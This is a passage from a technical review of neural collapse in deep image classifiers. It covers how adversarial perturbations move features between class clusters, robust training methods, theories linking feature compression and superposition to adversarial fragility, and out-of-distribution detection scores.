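The attacker's change and the random noise are about equally large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of 8/255 in each has a total length of 1.74, and the random noise has nearly the same length. But random noise spreads over all 3,072 dimensions and moves the image only about 0.03 in any one direction. An attacker who lines up all the changes with one direction moves the image up to 55 times as far along it. A network with ten classes needs only nine directions in feature space to tell them apart, so most random noise probably misses the pixel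 patterns that affect the decision.

Su and colleagues then grouped the perturbed images by the network's label for them, and much of the structure reappeared. For example, the average feature of the images now labeled "truck" pointed almost the same way as the original "truck" mean. Across classes, the angles between the new averages and the original means were generally small. For scale, 0.2 radians on their plots is about 11 degrees, while the means of different classes are 96 degrees apart. The new averages varied more in length than the original means. The researchers call this pattern "cluster leaping".

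The attacked features typically moved most of the way to the new class mean, even though the attack only raises the loss on the true label and doesn't target a particular class. They could have stopped just past the boundary, about 48 degrees from that mean. A feature that moves from one unit-length class mean to another travels a distance of 1.49 in response to a pixel change of at most 1.74, so it moves at least 0.86 times as far as the input. Random noise of the same length hardly moves the features.

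Untargeted attacks leave some predicted classes with many more images than others, which distorts the collapse metrics, so the researchers also ran targeted attacks. They perturbed every image towards the next class in numerical order, with the last class going to the first. All the attacks succeeded. The averages of the perturbed features again had the angles of a simplex frame, close to the original one, but their lengths were unequal and individual features were more scattered. Weaker perturbations, of 2/255 and 4/255, disturbed the collapse less.

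The simplex of class means may thus give an attacker convenient targets, since a feature that has moved to the wrong mean looks much like a genuine member of that class. A defender who checks for features far from every class mean would probably miss many of these attacks.

### Early layers

The fragility builds up with depth. Other researchers had found that within-class scatter shrinks steadily from layer to layer, and Su and colleagues reproduced this for clean images. In an ordinary network, the early layers showed the same degree of collapse on perturbed images as on clean ones, and the degree of collapse differed only in later layers.

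They also built a nearest-class-mean classifier from each layer's features. The classifiers from early layers correctly labelled about 40% of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images, for both training and test images, although the full network got none right.

This does not make early layers a good defence, because the attacker designed the perturbations to fool the full network and would very likely do better by attacking the early-layer classifier directly. The early layers of adversarially trained networks scored lower, but Su and colleagues give a similar warning about that comparison, because each network faced perturbations designed against it. The result does suggest that the perturbation is still small in the early layers and that later layers amplify it.

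Collapse in intermediate layers also has a practical use. *Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2024) looks for the depth at which choosing the nearest class mean already classifies almost all the data correctly. It argues that all later layers can have fixed simplex weights without harming training, which saves memory. If so, training those layers adds little accuracy on clean images, even though they are where perturbed images become misclassified.

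### Networks that learn to resist attacks

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the attacker's algorithm perturbs each batch of training images and the network learns from the perturbed versions. Su and colleagues continued this until their networks correctly labelled every training image, both clean and perturbed.

These networks collapsed too. The clean and perturbed features each formed a simplex. The angle between corresponding class means grew at first during training, then shrank towards zero, so the two simplices coincided. The perturbed features remained more scattered around the means. According to the researchers, an early network is too inaccurate for attacks to move features far from their class means. As clean accuracy improves and clusters form, attacks begin to move features between them, until the network learns to resist.

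Judging from adversarial training alone, one might think that robust networks need a simplex that holds under attack. TRADES, another well-known method of robust training, is a counterexample. Its loss has two parts:

cross-entropy on the clean image + 6 × KL(prediction on clean image, prediction on perturbed image)

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first part of the loss rewards the right label, and the second rewards giving the same answer after a perturbation. Su and colleagues drove both parts close to zero, but the collapse metrics, including within-class variability, stayed about ten times higher than under adversarial training. The class means did not approach a simplex frame, even long after the terminal phase had begun. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, and they concluded that robust classification does not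 require neural collapse.

It is not clear why TRADES avoids collapse. Both parts of its loss would be small if every clean and perturbed feature equaled its class mean and the means formed a simplex, so the loss does not obviously rule out collapse.

Collapse on the training set, even when it holds under attack, is also a poor guide to robustness on new images. Adversarially trained networks had perfect accuracy and a shared simplex on their perturbed training images, but their robust accuracy on test images was below 40%, and the perturbed test features did not form a simplex. Near the end of adversarial training, robust test accuracy rose even as the class means on test data moved further from a simplex frame (a rise in the NC2 metric).

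### Robust networks have smaller simplices

Most collapse metrics don't measure the overall size of the simplex, but adversarial training changes it. Cao, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Prevalence of simplex compression in adversarial deep neural networks*, found that the simplex shrinks under adversarial training, and shrinks more as the permitted perturbation grows. They observed this across a wide range of models and datasets and developed a theory to explain it.

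The Lipschitz constant L, the most a network can stretch distances, gives a rough idea of why this might happen. Suppose two images from different classes are a distance D apart, and the network must keep its features unchanged within a radius ε of each. The features must then change from one class mean to the other within the remaining gap of D − 2ε, so the class means can be at most L(D − 2ε) apart. With D = 10 and L = 1, this limit is 10 when ε is 0, 8 when ε is 1 and 4 when ε is 3. Real training does not hold L fixed, so this is only a sketch, but it gives the right direction of the effect.

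Cao and colleagues found that networks trained to withstand larger perturbations have class means that are closer together, and so have smaller feature margins. These networks can still be more robust because the guaranteed input margin is the feature margin divided by L. If a network's feature margin halves but L falls to a quarter, its guaranteed input margin doubles. Without knowing how much the network stretches its inputs, the size of the simplex is no more useful than its shape for predicting robustness.

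### Fixing the simplex in advance

If the simplex itself made networks robust, we could build it into them. Zhu and colleagues showed that fixing the final layer's weights to a simplex does not reduce accuracy. Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024), in *Guiding Neural Collapse*, proposed a more flexible version. At each training step, their method computes the simplex frame closest to the current class means and uses it as the final weights, so the features do not have to rotate towards an arbitrary fixed frame. The benefits they report are faster convergence and more stable training.

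The strongest evidence that a built-in simplex might improve robustness comes from outside image classification. In *3D-ANC*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) classified point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in three dimensions. They replaced the final layer of three networks (PointNet, DGCNN and PCT) with a simplex frame and trained the features to align with it. They also let the frame rotate during training and added a loss that pulls each feature towards its own class mean and away from the nearest other class mean. They then tested the networks with five attacks that shifted, added or deleted points in objects from ModelNet40, a dataset with 40 categories. The table gives each network's average accuracy under these attacks.

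| Defence | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 27.2% | 47.5% |
| Removing outlying points | 45.6% | 31.4% | 53.6% |
| Adversarial training | 25.3% | 28.6% | 41.4% |
| Cleaning the input with a diffusion model | 47.9% | 46.9% | 61.5% |
| Full 3D-ANC method | 78.8% | 80.9% | 77.3% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the simplex layer. On PointNet, adding it without the rotation or the extra loss raised average accuracy under attack by 38.1 percentage points, compared with 39.3 for the full method, and lowered accuracy on clean objects by 0.6 points. The full method outperformed other defences less clearly against four attacks that mostly preserve an object's shape. It averaged 63.6% accuracy against them on PointNet, compared with 54.9% for the diffusion defence, but other defences beat it on two of the four.

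These gains are large, but the simplex alone may not explain them. The new layer came with a new loss, which replaces cross-entropy and pulls the score for the correct class towards a fixed target. According to the appendix of the extended version, *3D-ANC* (2025), the method also removes outlying points from each object before classifying it. The table suggests that this step alone produces only a small part of the gain, but it may do more in combination with the new layer.

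The choice of attacks also matters, because all nine predate the defence and most rely on the network's gradients. A defence can defeat gradient-based attacks by making the gradients uninformative, even if the decision boundary stays close to the inputs. Ruling this out would require attacks designed around the new loss and the outlier filter. The adversarial training baseline may also have been poor, since it did worse than no defence on two of the three networks, even though adversarial training is among the most effective defences for images.

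Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.96 between robustness and how cleanly the features separate into classes, measured across nine versions of PointNet. The five versions without a simplex layer had average accuracies under attack between 25% and 46%, while the four with one had averages between 71% and 79%. Because the two groups are so far apart, almost any property that differs between them would correlate strongly with robustness.

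Given the image results, simplex weights alone are unlikely to be enough to make a network robust. The ordinary networks of Su and colleagues ended training with weights close to a simplex frame, and the attack still reduced their accuracy to zero. The final layer works the same way whether those weights were learned or fixed from the start. If the point-cloud networks really are more robust, it is probably because the new training changed the layers below, perhaps so that they amplify small input changes less.

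### Is collapse necessary or sufficient?

Collapse on clean training images does not guarantee robustness, since ordinary networks can have it and still misclassify every attacked image. The TRADES result is good evidence that robustness does not require collapse either, although it comes from one training method and two network designs.

A condition stronger than collapse would guarantee robustness. If every image within a distance ε of a given image has a feature close to the right class mean, no perturbation smaller than ε can change the label. Adversarial training comes close to achieving this for training images, but robustness in use depends on the regions around images the network has never seen, which collapse metrics computed on the training set don't measure.

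Collapse may make a network slightly harder to fool, as the 2020 measurements suggest, or slightly easier, as we would expect if *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* is right about the cause. Measuring L in networks with equal accuracy and loss but different degrees of collapse would test this better than following a single network through training.

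## Does compressing features make networks fragile?

Several theories attribute adversarial fragility to compression. They hold that training keeps only part of the information that separates the classes, so an attacker has to disturb only that part. But compression refers to different things in different theories. Some concern the features just before the final layer, where neural collapse happens. Others concern the weights, the crowding of concepts within a layer, or the few directions in pixel space that affect the network's answer.

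### Averaging the clusters within a class

A class often contains several distinct groups. For example, "vehicle" might cover cars, ships and aeroplanes. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied what a small network learns from such data. Their inputs have d coordinates and fall into k clusters, whose centres are perpendicular to one another and have length √d. Each example is a randomly chosen centre plus standard normal noise in every coordinate. Each cluster belongs to either the positive or the negative class, with a comparable number of clusters in each, and the network is trained only on the class labels.

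The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each computing an inner product with the input and replacing negative results with zero. Half the units, the positive ones, add to the score for the positive class, and the other half, the negative ones, subtract from it. Li and colleagues proved that, from small random starting weights, gradient descent brings the weights of every positive unit close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and those of every negative unit close to a multiple of the sum of the negative centres. The resulting network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but a perturbation of length about √(d/k) makes it misclassify nearly all of them. A network with one unit per cluster could withstand perturbations of order √d.

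Take d = 10,000 and k = 100, with 50 clusters in each class. Each centre has length 100, and an input at a positive centre has an inner product of 10,000 with the sum of the positive centres and 0 with the sum of the negative ones. Now subtract a hundredth of every positive centre and add a hundredth of every negative one. These hundred small steps are perpendicular and have length 1, so together they have length 10. The positive total falls to 5,000 and the negative total rises to 5,000, which puts the input on the decision boundary. Yet the input has barely moved towards any single cluster. Its inner product with its own centre is still 9,900, and with each negative centre it is only 100, no more than the noise typically contributes. A unit devoted to one cluster could ignore a change that small. Two centres are 141 apart, so the best possible classifier could withstand perturbations of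 up to about 71. (The theorem assumes a much higher dimension, of order k¹⁰ or more, but the arithmetic is the same.)

The result extends *The double-edged sword of implicit bias* (Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro, 2023). As Li and colleagues describe it, that paper showed that unlimited training on similar data produces an accurate but fragile network even though a robust one exists. The newer theorem covers a finite number of training steps and identifies the weights, as Min and Vidal had conjectured.

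Finer labels make the trained network more robust. If every example is labelled with its cluster, gradient descent aligns each unit with a single cluster centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class network that withstands perturbations of order √d, the best possible up to a constant. The labels alone do not guarantee this. Li and colleagues also construct a fragile network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly, but gradient descent does not produce it.

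To test this on images, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained one ResNet18 on the two merged labels and another on the original ten. They then tested both on the two-way task. As the permitted perturbation grew, the network trained on ten labels stayed more accurate. The same happened on MNIST, where the two-way task was to tell odd digits from even ones. Ten labels also give a network more information per image, so the gain might not come entirely from avoiding averages. But in a separate test on CIFAR-10, the weights did match the prediction. With two labels, each weight vector was about equally similar to the average features of all five classes on its side, while with ten labels, each mostly matched the average features of one class.

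Neural collapse doesn't explain why the feature-averaging network is fragile and the network with finer labels is robust, because both collapse, at least approximately. The theorem's formula for the weights implies that the averaging network sends every positive example to nearly the same hidden feature and every negative example to another, so its features collapse to two points. The network with finer labels sends each cluster to its own point, and these k points form a simplex frame once centred. The averaging network collapses its features by adding up weak evidence from many directions, which lets an attacker spread a small perturbation over all of them.

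### One useful direction out of d

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* makes a broader claim. A "feature" here is a direction in the input, and "compression" means that the network's decision depends on only a small part of the difference between two classes.

The simplest theorem assumes d classes with one example each, where every example is a list of d standard normal numbers. Any two examples are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest example can withstand any perturbation shorter than about half that distance, √(d/2), which is 71 for d = 10,000.

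A linear network that gives each example a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other is far less robust than the best classifier. The score for class i is an inner product with a vector that must be perpendicular to the other d − 1 examples, which leaves only one possible direction in d dimensions. Example i has length 100, but its component along that direction is a standard normal number, typically about 1 in size. Cancelling this component reduces the correct score to 0. The proof gives a perturbation that also raises another class's score to 1, and its formula implies a root-mean-square length of 2 for any d. Half of that perturbation produces a tie. The network therefore withstands a perturbation of about 1, compared with 71 for the best classifier, and this ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

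The theorem depends on having as many examples as dimensions. With k random examples in d dimensions, the part of one example that is perpendicular to all the others has a typical length of √(d − k + 1). For 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions that is 99.5, almost the full length of 100, so a linear network would lose very little robustness. This explains why giving every cluster its own label makes the network robust in Li and colleagues' setting, where the cluster centres are few and perpendicular, but not here.

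This first theorem does not concern NC1, because a class with one example has no scatter to remove. A second theorem is closer to NC1. Its data has 2ᵈ examples, each a sum of d random vectors with plus or minus signs, and the sign of the last vector determines the class. The theorem assumes a linear network that gives every example in a class the same scores. Such a network has to ignore the other d − 1 vectors, which again leaves one direction. This makes it fragile, because a perturbation of constant size can change the label even though the classes are at least a multiple of √d apart. A nonlinear network, however, can collapse on the training images and still have a small Lipschitz constant.

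For nonlinear networks, the paper replaces the theorem with an estimate. The estimate depends on θ, the angle between the gradient and a straight line from an image to the nearest image of another class. The gradient is the direction in which the gap between the two classes' scores changes fastest. An attacker follows the gradient, so if it has about the same size everywhere, the attacker has to move the image only about cos θ times the length of the line. For two random directions in d dimensions, the cosine is typically about 1/√d.

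The ImageNet check used Inception-ResNet-v2, a large image classifier, with four photographs of English springers. For each, the researchers found the closest photograph of an Afghan hound and attacked the springer until the network labelled it an Afghan hound. The attacks were roughly 6% to 8% as long as half the distance between the photographs, in fair agreement with the theory's prediction of 3.5% to 8%. The cosines alone would give a much smaller prediction. For three of the springers they averaged only about 0.002 to 0.003, which would imply attacks of under 1%. The theory's prediction is larger because it also includes the size of the gradient, which must have been much larger between the photographs than at the springer. That conflicts with the assumption behind the simple estimate.

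Half the distance between two photographs is also a doubtful standard for the robustness of the best possible classifier. The photographs differ in background and pose as well as breed, so the line between them would have a small cosine with the gradient of almost any sensible classifier. A check on MNIST avoided this problem by comparing a handwritten 7 with a copy partly erased to look like a 1. The attacks needed 25% to 82% of half the distance between these two images. The worst case for 784-pixel images, 1/√d, would be 3.6%, so this network was far from it.

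### More concepts than dimensions

A network can represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. This works because few concepts are active in any one input, but activating one concept also slightly changes the readings of others, an effect called interference.

Suppose a layer holds 100 concepts in 20 dimensions, so that two concepts' directions typically have a cosine of about 0.2 in absolute value. To raise the reading of one concept, an attacker could change each of the other 99 by 0.05, up or down depending on the sign of the cosine. These changes have a combined length of 0.5 and raise the reading by about 1. Changing only the concept itself by 0.5 would raise its reading by only 0.5.

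Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether attacks use this interference. They first trained small linear networks to say which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, after squeezing the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. If E is the matrix that maps the input into this narrow layer, and wₛ and wₜ are the final weights of the true class and the attacker's target, the best perturbation of a given length is proportional to

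Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

Projected gradient descent found perturbations that had cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with those given by this formula. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. Attacks also transferred between networks with similar arrangements of class directions. The transfer rate was 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 5% when the inputs were uncorrelated.

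The researchers then put a narrow layer before the final layer of a vision transformer. For each attack, they calculated how much the final weights of each of the other classes overlapped with wₜ − wₛ, and compared this with how much the perturbation pushed the image towards that class. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Width of the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Average size of the cosine between class weights | Correlation between overlap and push |
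|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The correlation shows that interference shapes the pattern of an attack when a network has few dimensions for its features, but it doesn't measure how small a successful attack can be.

Neural collapse is a different condition, in which the classes form a simplex frame. Ten classes need nine dimensions for this, so the networks of width 2, 3 and 5 could not have reached it. The networks of width 10 could, and their average cosine of 0.12 is close to the simplex value of 1/9, or 0.11. In an exact simplex frame, every other class has the same cosine with the true class as with the target, so its overlap with wₜ − wₛ is zero and the pattern that Stevinson and colleagues look for disappears. Yet the attacks of Su and colleagues reduced ordinary networks with nearly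 collapsed features to 0% accuracy. Interference between the classes in the final layer is therefore unlikely to be the main reason, although superposition in earlier layers could contribute.

Strong weight decay can produce similar crowding without a narrow layer. As Stevinson and colleagues raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variation in the features fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Six directions are too few for a ten-class simplex, so the strongest weight decay compressed the features beyond what neural collapse requires.

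Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks to reconstruct 100 concepts from 20 hidden units, and varied how often each concept was active. Making concepts rarer increased superposition. It also increased vulnerability, except in one range where the networks stored concepts in opposite pairs and vulnerability dropped. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Some of the resulting networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the concepts' directions seems to matter as well as their number.

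In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18 networks that had been trained to resist attacks of different sizes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs each activation from a few learned directions, which should be easier when there is less superposition. The autoencoders reconstructed activations better for the more robust networks. This fits the theory, but reconstruction quality is an indirect measure of superposition, and the result does not show that reducing superposition would make a ResNet robust.

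### A few strong directions in the weights

A layer's weights can also be compressed. A weight matrix is easy to compress if a few of its singular values or rows account for most of its norm. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) showed that both forms of compressibility can raise an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

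For singular values, the reason is simple. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared one, and the most that the matrix can stretch any vector is

‖W‖ / √(stable rank)

If a matrix W has a Frobenius norm of 10 and 100 equal singular values, its stable rank is 100 and it stretches inputs by at most a factor of 1. If it has the same norm but only four equal nonzero singular values, its stable rank is 4 and the maximum stretch is 5. An attacker who finds one of those four directions gets five times the effect that the same size of perturbation would have on the first matrix. How much of this reaches the output depends on whether the next layer is sensitive to the same direction.

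To test the mechanism, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and added a penalty that concentrated the weights in fewer singular values. They rescaled the weight matrix at every step to keep ‖W‖ fixed, so a change in the overall size of the weights could not explain the result. As the penalty grew, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations lined up with the strongest directions in the weights and caused larger changes in the hidden features. Similar penalties also made ResNet18 and other convolutional networks less robust, and these networks remained less robust under adversarial training. The disadvantage also carried over to a new task when the researchers kept the features from CIFAR-100 and trained only a new final layer on CIFAR-10.

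The theory also predicts that a single pattern, called a universal perturbation, can fool a network on many different images, because a strong direction in the weights is the same for every input. Concentrating the weights did make networks more vulnerable to such patterns. Increasing the overall size of the weights made networks easier to attack one image at a time, but no more vulnerable to universal perturbations.

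Features can collapse without the weights being concentrated in this sense, because a simplex frame has equal nonzero singular values and the layers below can produce it in many ways. A collapsed network needs only K − 1 directions in its last layers, so weight decay may well remove the other directions from those layers. Losing directions raises the maximum stretch when ‖W‖ is fixed, but weight decay also lets ‖W‖ shrink, so the maximum stretch need not rise.

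### Class regions that fill the input space

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) consider, for each class, the set of all possible images to which a network assigns more than 90% probability of that class. Most of these images look nothing like the class to a person. The researchers argue that each set has so many dimensions that every image lies close to it.

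They sample the set by starting from random noise and changing the pixels until the network is confident. They then measure the spread of the samples with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where the λs are the variances along the D independent directions of image space. The ratio is 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while natural photographs of one class had a ratio of about 10. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave equally extreme results, even for a caption of random letters.

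A toy model connects dimension to distance. If the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. For CIFAR-10, the first term is 509 when d is 20 and only 2 when d is 3,060. The usual attack limit of 8/255 per colour value allows a squared length of 3. The second term can add to the distance if the region is small.

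A network that extracts few features can have class regions that extend in thousands of directions. If its answer depends on only a few directions in pixel space, an image can change freely in all the others and stay in the same class. Measuring the extent of these regions is still different from measuring neural collapse, which concerns only the training images.

The theory predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional class regions. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, none of them trained to reduce the dimension. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. One network, with 71% accuracy under attack, produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer for its lowest-dimensional classes, while samples from standard networks looked like noise.

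However, the sampling method alone could produce much of this correlation. The random starting images vary almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network is so fragile that slightly changing the noise makes it classify the image as a cat with high confidence, the finished sample is still mostly the original noise, and the measured dimension will be high whatever the shape of the region. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave more structure in the sample. We would therefore expect robust networks to have lower measured dimensions under almost any explanation of fragility. Sampling the same regions from other starting points would be a better test.

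### Is there a single root cause?

Some of these theories make conflicting predictions. Li and colleagues' theorem implies that splitting classes into finer labels should improve robustness. Superposition implies that adding classes without adding dimensions should reduce it, and in Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, accuracy under attack did fall as classes were added at a fixed width. The ResNet18 results can't show which effect is stronger, because ResNet18 has 512 feature dimensions, far more than ten classes need. Training a network with finer labels and a narrow final feature layer would test this.

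Another test is to vary the image size. The gap between a network's robustness and the best possible robustness grows as √d in the feature compression theorem, where d is the number of input dimensions, and as √k under feature averaging, where k is the number of clusters. Increasing d while holding k fixed should therefore widen the gap under feature compression but not under feature averaging.

None of these experiments isolated the effect of neural collapse, because none varied NC1 while holding accuracy, loss and weight size fixed. Finer labels change the number of points to which the features can collapse, and the narrowest layer in the vision transformer lowered clean accuracy by 30 percentage points. Barsbey and colleagues had the cleanest control, a fixed weight norm, but they varied the compressibility of the weights rather than the scatter of the features.

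An older explanation attributes this fragility to the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argued that networks rely on patterns in images that predict the label but that people do not notice. In its best-known experiment, the researchers perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled them as that class and trained a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary images correctly. This suggests that the perturbations contained patterns also found in real images of the class, because a perturbation towards "cat" that only exploited a defect in one network should not teach another to recognise real cats.

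Defenders of the compression theories have replies. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain mixtures of useful concepts that interfere with one another. In a University of Iowa (2026) news release, Ziqing Lu, a joint first author of the feature compression paper, said fragility is not just due to such patterns in the data. The paper cites later work in which networks trained on supposedly robust patterns were still highly fragile under stronger attacks. This is evidence that the data is not the whole explanation, but it does not establish that compression explains the fragility.

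The amount of training data may also affect robustness. Salvatore and colleagues cite a proof that, in a simple Gaussian model, learning to classify robustly takes more examples than learning to classify accurately, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. This could help explain why adversarially trained networks can resist attacks on every training image but still fail to resist them on most new images.

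The case for a single root cause is therefore weak. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for fragility, but don't claim that it is necessary, and they point out that an attack will exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. A network could have several of these weaknesses, and correcting the easiest one to exploit would protect it only from perturbations too small to exploit the next.

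## Does collapse help or hurt on unfamiliar inputs?

An unfamiliar input may be a new photograph of a familiar class, which is the simpler case, or an out-of-distribution input.

### New images of familiar classes

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) defines two ways in which NC1 could extend to new images. Under strong test collapse, the feature of every new image converges to the point for its correct class as training continues. Under weak test collapse, it converges to one of the K points, possibly the wrong one. Both definitions require this convergence for a training set of any fixed size.

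Strong test collapse is not realistic. A network trained on ten images would have to send every new image to the right point, so ten images would be enough to learn the best possible classifier. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, since we could take a finished classifier and add layers that replace each feature with a code for the predicted label. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce it, because images vary continuously and the network would have to map all of them to K separate points.

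Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five of the datasets from the 2020 study, without augmentation, until the loss was close to zero. They measured the scatter of features around their class means, relative to the spread of the means. On test images, this ratio stayed well above its value on training images and did not become negligible for any network on any dataset. Han, Papyan and Donoho claim that test data does collapse, but slowly. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse, since scatter can fall for a long time without approaching zero.

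As Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the scatter of test features fell but the scatter of training features rose. Ranking these networks by training NC1 would therefore put the one trained on the least data first. The researchers expect the training scatter to vanish at every size if training continues indefinitely. Collapse on the training set is also unnecessary for accuracy on new images, because a network that sees each example at most once, as in much large-scale pretraining, can be just as accurate without ever fitting its training set closely enough to collapse.

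Full collapse on test images would make the features almost useless for other tasks. Suppose we merge the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and train a network whose features collapse to one point per group for every image. A new classifier that uses these features to recover the original ten classes cannot exceed 20% accuracy, because all five classes in a group have identical features.

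Hui and colleagues tested a milder version of this example. They trained a ResNet18 to label images from eight CIFAR-10 classes as objects or animals, and saved copies of the network during training. They then trained each copy further on other images, using all eight class labels. The copies with more collapsed training features ended up less accurate, and a similar experiment on MNIST gave the same result. The more collapsed copies may also have differed in other ways, such as the size of their weights, so collapse might not be the cause.

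### Detecting a foreign input

When a network receives an input from a class it wasn't trained on, it should detect that the input is unfamiliar, and its features should be detailed enough for a new classifier to learn that class. Collapse might help with detection, because tight clusters leave empty space where the features of an unfamiliar input would stand out. But it might hurt transfer to new classes, because a network forms tight clusters by discarding the differences within each class.

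A detector gives each input a score and rejects those below a threshold. AUROC, a common measure of a detector's quality, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen foreign one, so guessing gives 50%. Detection error, another common measure, is the share of foreign inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

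Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, derive a score from NC1 and NC3. Together, these properties imply that the centred feature h − μ of a training image approaches a positive multiple of the weight vector for its class. The centred feature of a familiar image should therefore point along the weight vector w_c of its predicted class c. They measure this with

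closeness = w_c · (h − μ) / ‖h − μ‖

which equals the length of w_c times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If w_c has length 2, a feature 20 degrees away from it gets 1.88 and a feature 60 degrees away gets 1.00.

The closeness does not depend on the length of the centred feature, so Liu and Qin add a term for length:

score = closeness + α‖h‖₁

‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the feature's coordinates. With α = 0.001, a familiar feature with a sum of 800 would gain 0.8 and a foreign feature with a sum of 500 would gain 0.5. Liu and Qin argue that training pushes familiar features, but not foreign ones, outward to form a simplex frame. But a simplex frame can have any size, so NC2 alone does not imply long features. A more direct reason for familiar features to be long is that cross-entropy falls as the correct scores grow, and longer features give larger scores.

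The detector depends on unfamiliar inputs not collapsing onto the class means. If the network mapped every input to one of these K means, a violin mapped to the "truck" mean would get the same score as a real truck.

*NECO*, by Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, also uses the geometry of collapse, but compares a feature with the whole simplex instead of a single class. Its score is the largest class score multiplied by the fraction of the feature's length that lies in the main directions of the training features. For a feature of length 10 whose part in those directions has length 3, the fraction is 0.3. The two methods treat ambiguous features differently. In a ten-class simplex, a feature halfway between two class means lies entirely in the main directions, so its fraction is 1, but its cosine with either class's weight vector is only 0.67.

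Liu and Qin tested their detector on two ready-made networks, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC over six foreign datasets for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to nearby training features, and Scale rescales each feature before combining the class scores.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
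| Highest predicted probability | 89.83% | 81.55% |
| Nearest neighbour | 92.18% | 82.55% |
| Scale | 86.01% | 90.28% |
| NECO | 90.03% | 85.93% |
| Liu and Qin, closeness only | 90.47% | 84.41% |
| Liu and Qin, full score | 90.46% | 88.56% |

The full score has the highest average across the two benchmarks, but it isn't the best on either. On CIFAR-10 it barely improves on the highest predicted probability, the simplest detector. On ImageNet it lowers the detection error from 57% to 39%, and more than half of the gain in AUROC comes from the length term, which Liu and Qin attribute to weaker clustering. Foreign classes that resemble familiar ones remain difficult. On SSB-hard, a set of such classes for ImageNet, the detector still accepted 73% of foreign images. For such cases, Wang, Qin and colleagues' *BootOOD* transforms familiar features into artificial foreign ones and trains a detector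 on them.

These results require only partial collapse. The supplement to *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* compares the closeness score with the distance from a feature to the point where full collapse would put it. Averaged over the ImageNet benchmark, this distance gives an AUROC of 75%, against 84% for closeness. If familiar features had reached those points, distance should have worked very well. In another network, trained for 100 passes through CIFAR-10, the detector already outperformed the highest predicted probability after 50 passes, with an AUROC of 94.4% against 91.3% when the unfamiliar inputs were images of house numbers.

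### Separate layers for detection and transfer

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measured detection and transfer in the same networks. They trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and took foreign images from eight other datasets, including birds, flowers and aircraft. For detection they used the energy score, which combines all the class scores and is high when at least one of them is large. For transfer they trained a probe on the frozen features to recognise the classes of each foreign dataset, and measured the probe's error. Across the layers of a VGG17, stronger collapse correlated with better detection (0.77) and with worse transfer (0.60).

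They concluded that one set of features cannot serve both purposes well, and built networks with two parts. The lower part, called the encoder, supplies features for transfer. To keep these features from collapsing, the researchers scale them to unit length and add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = −(1/N) Σ log(distance from feature i to its nearest neighbour)

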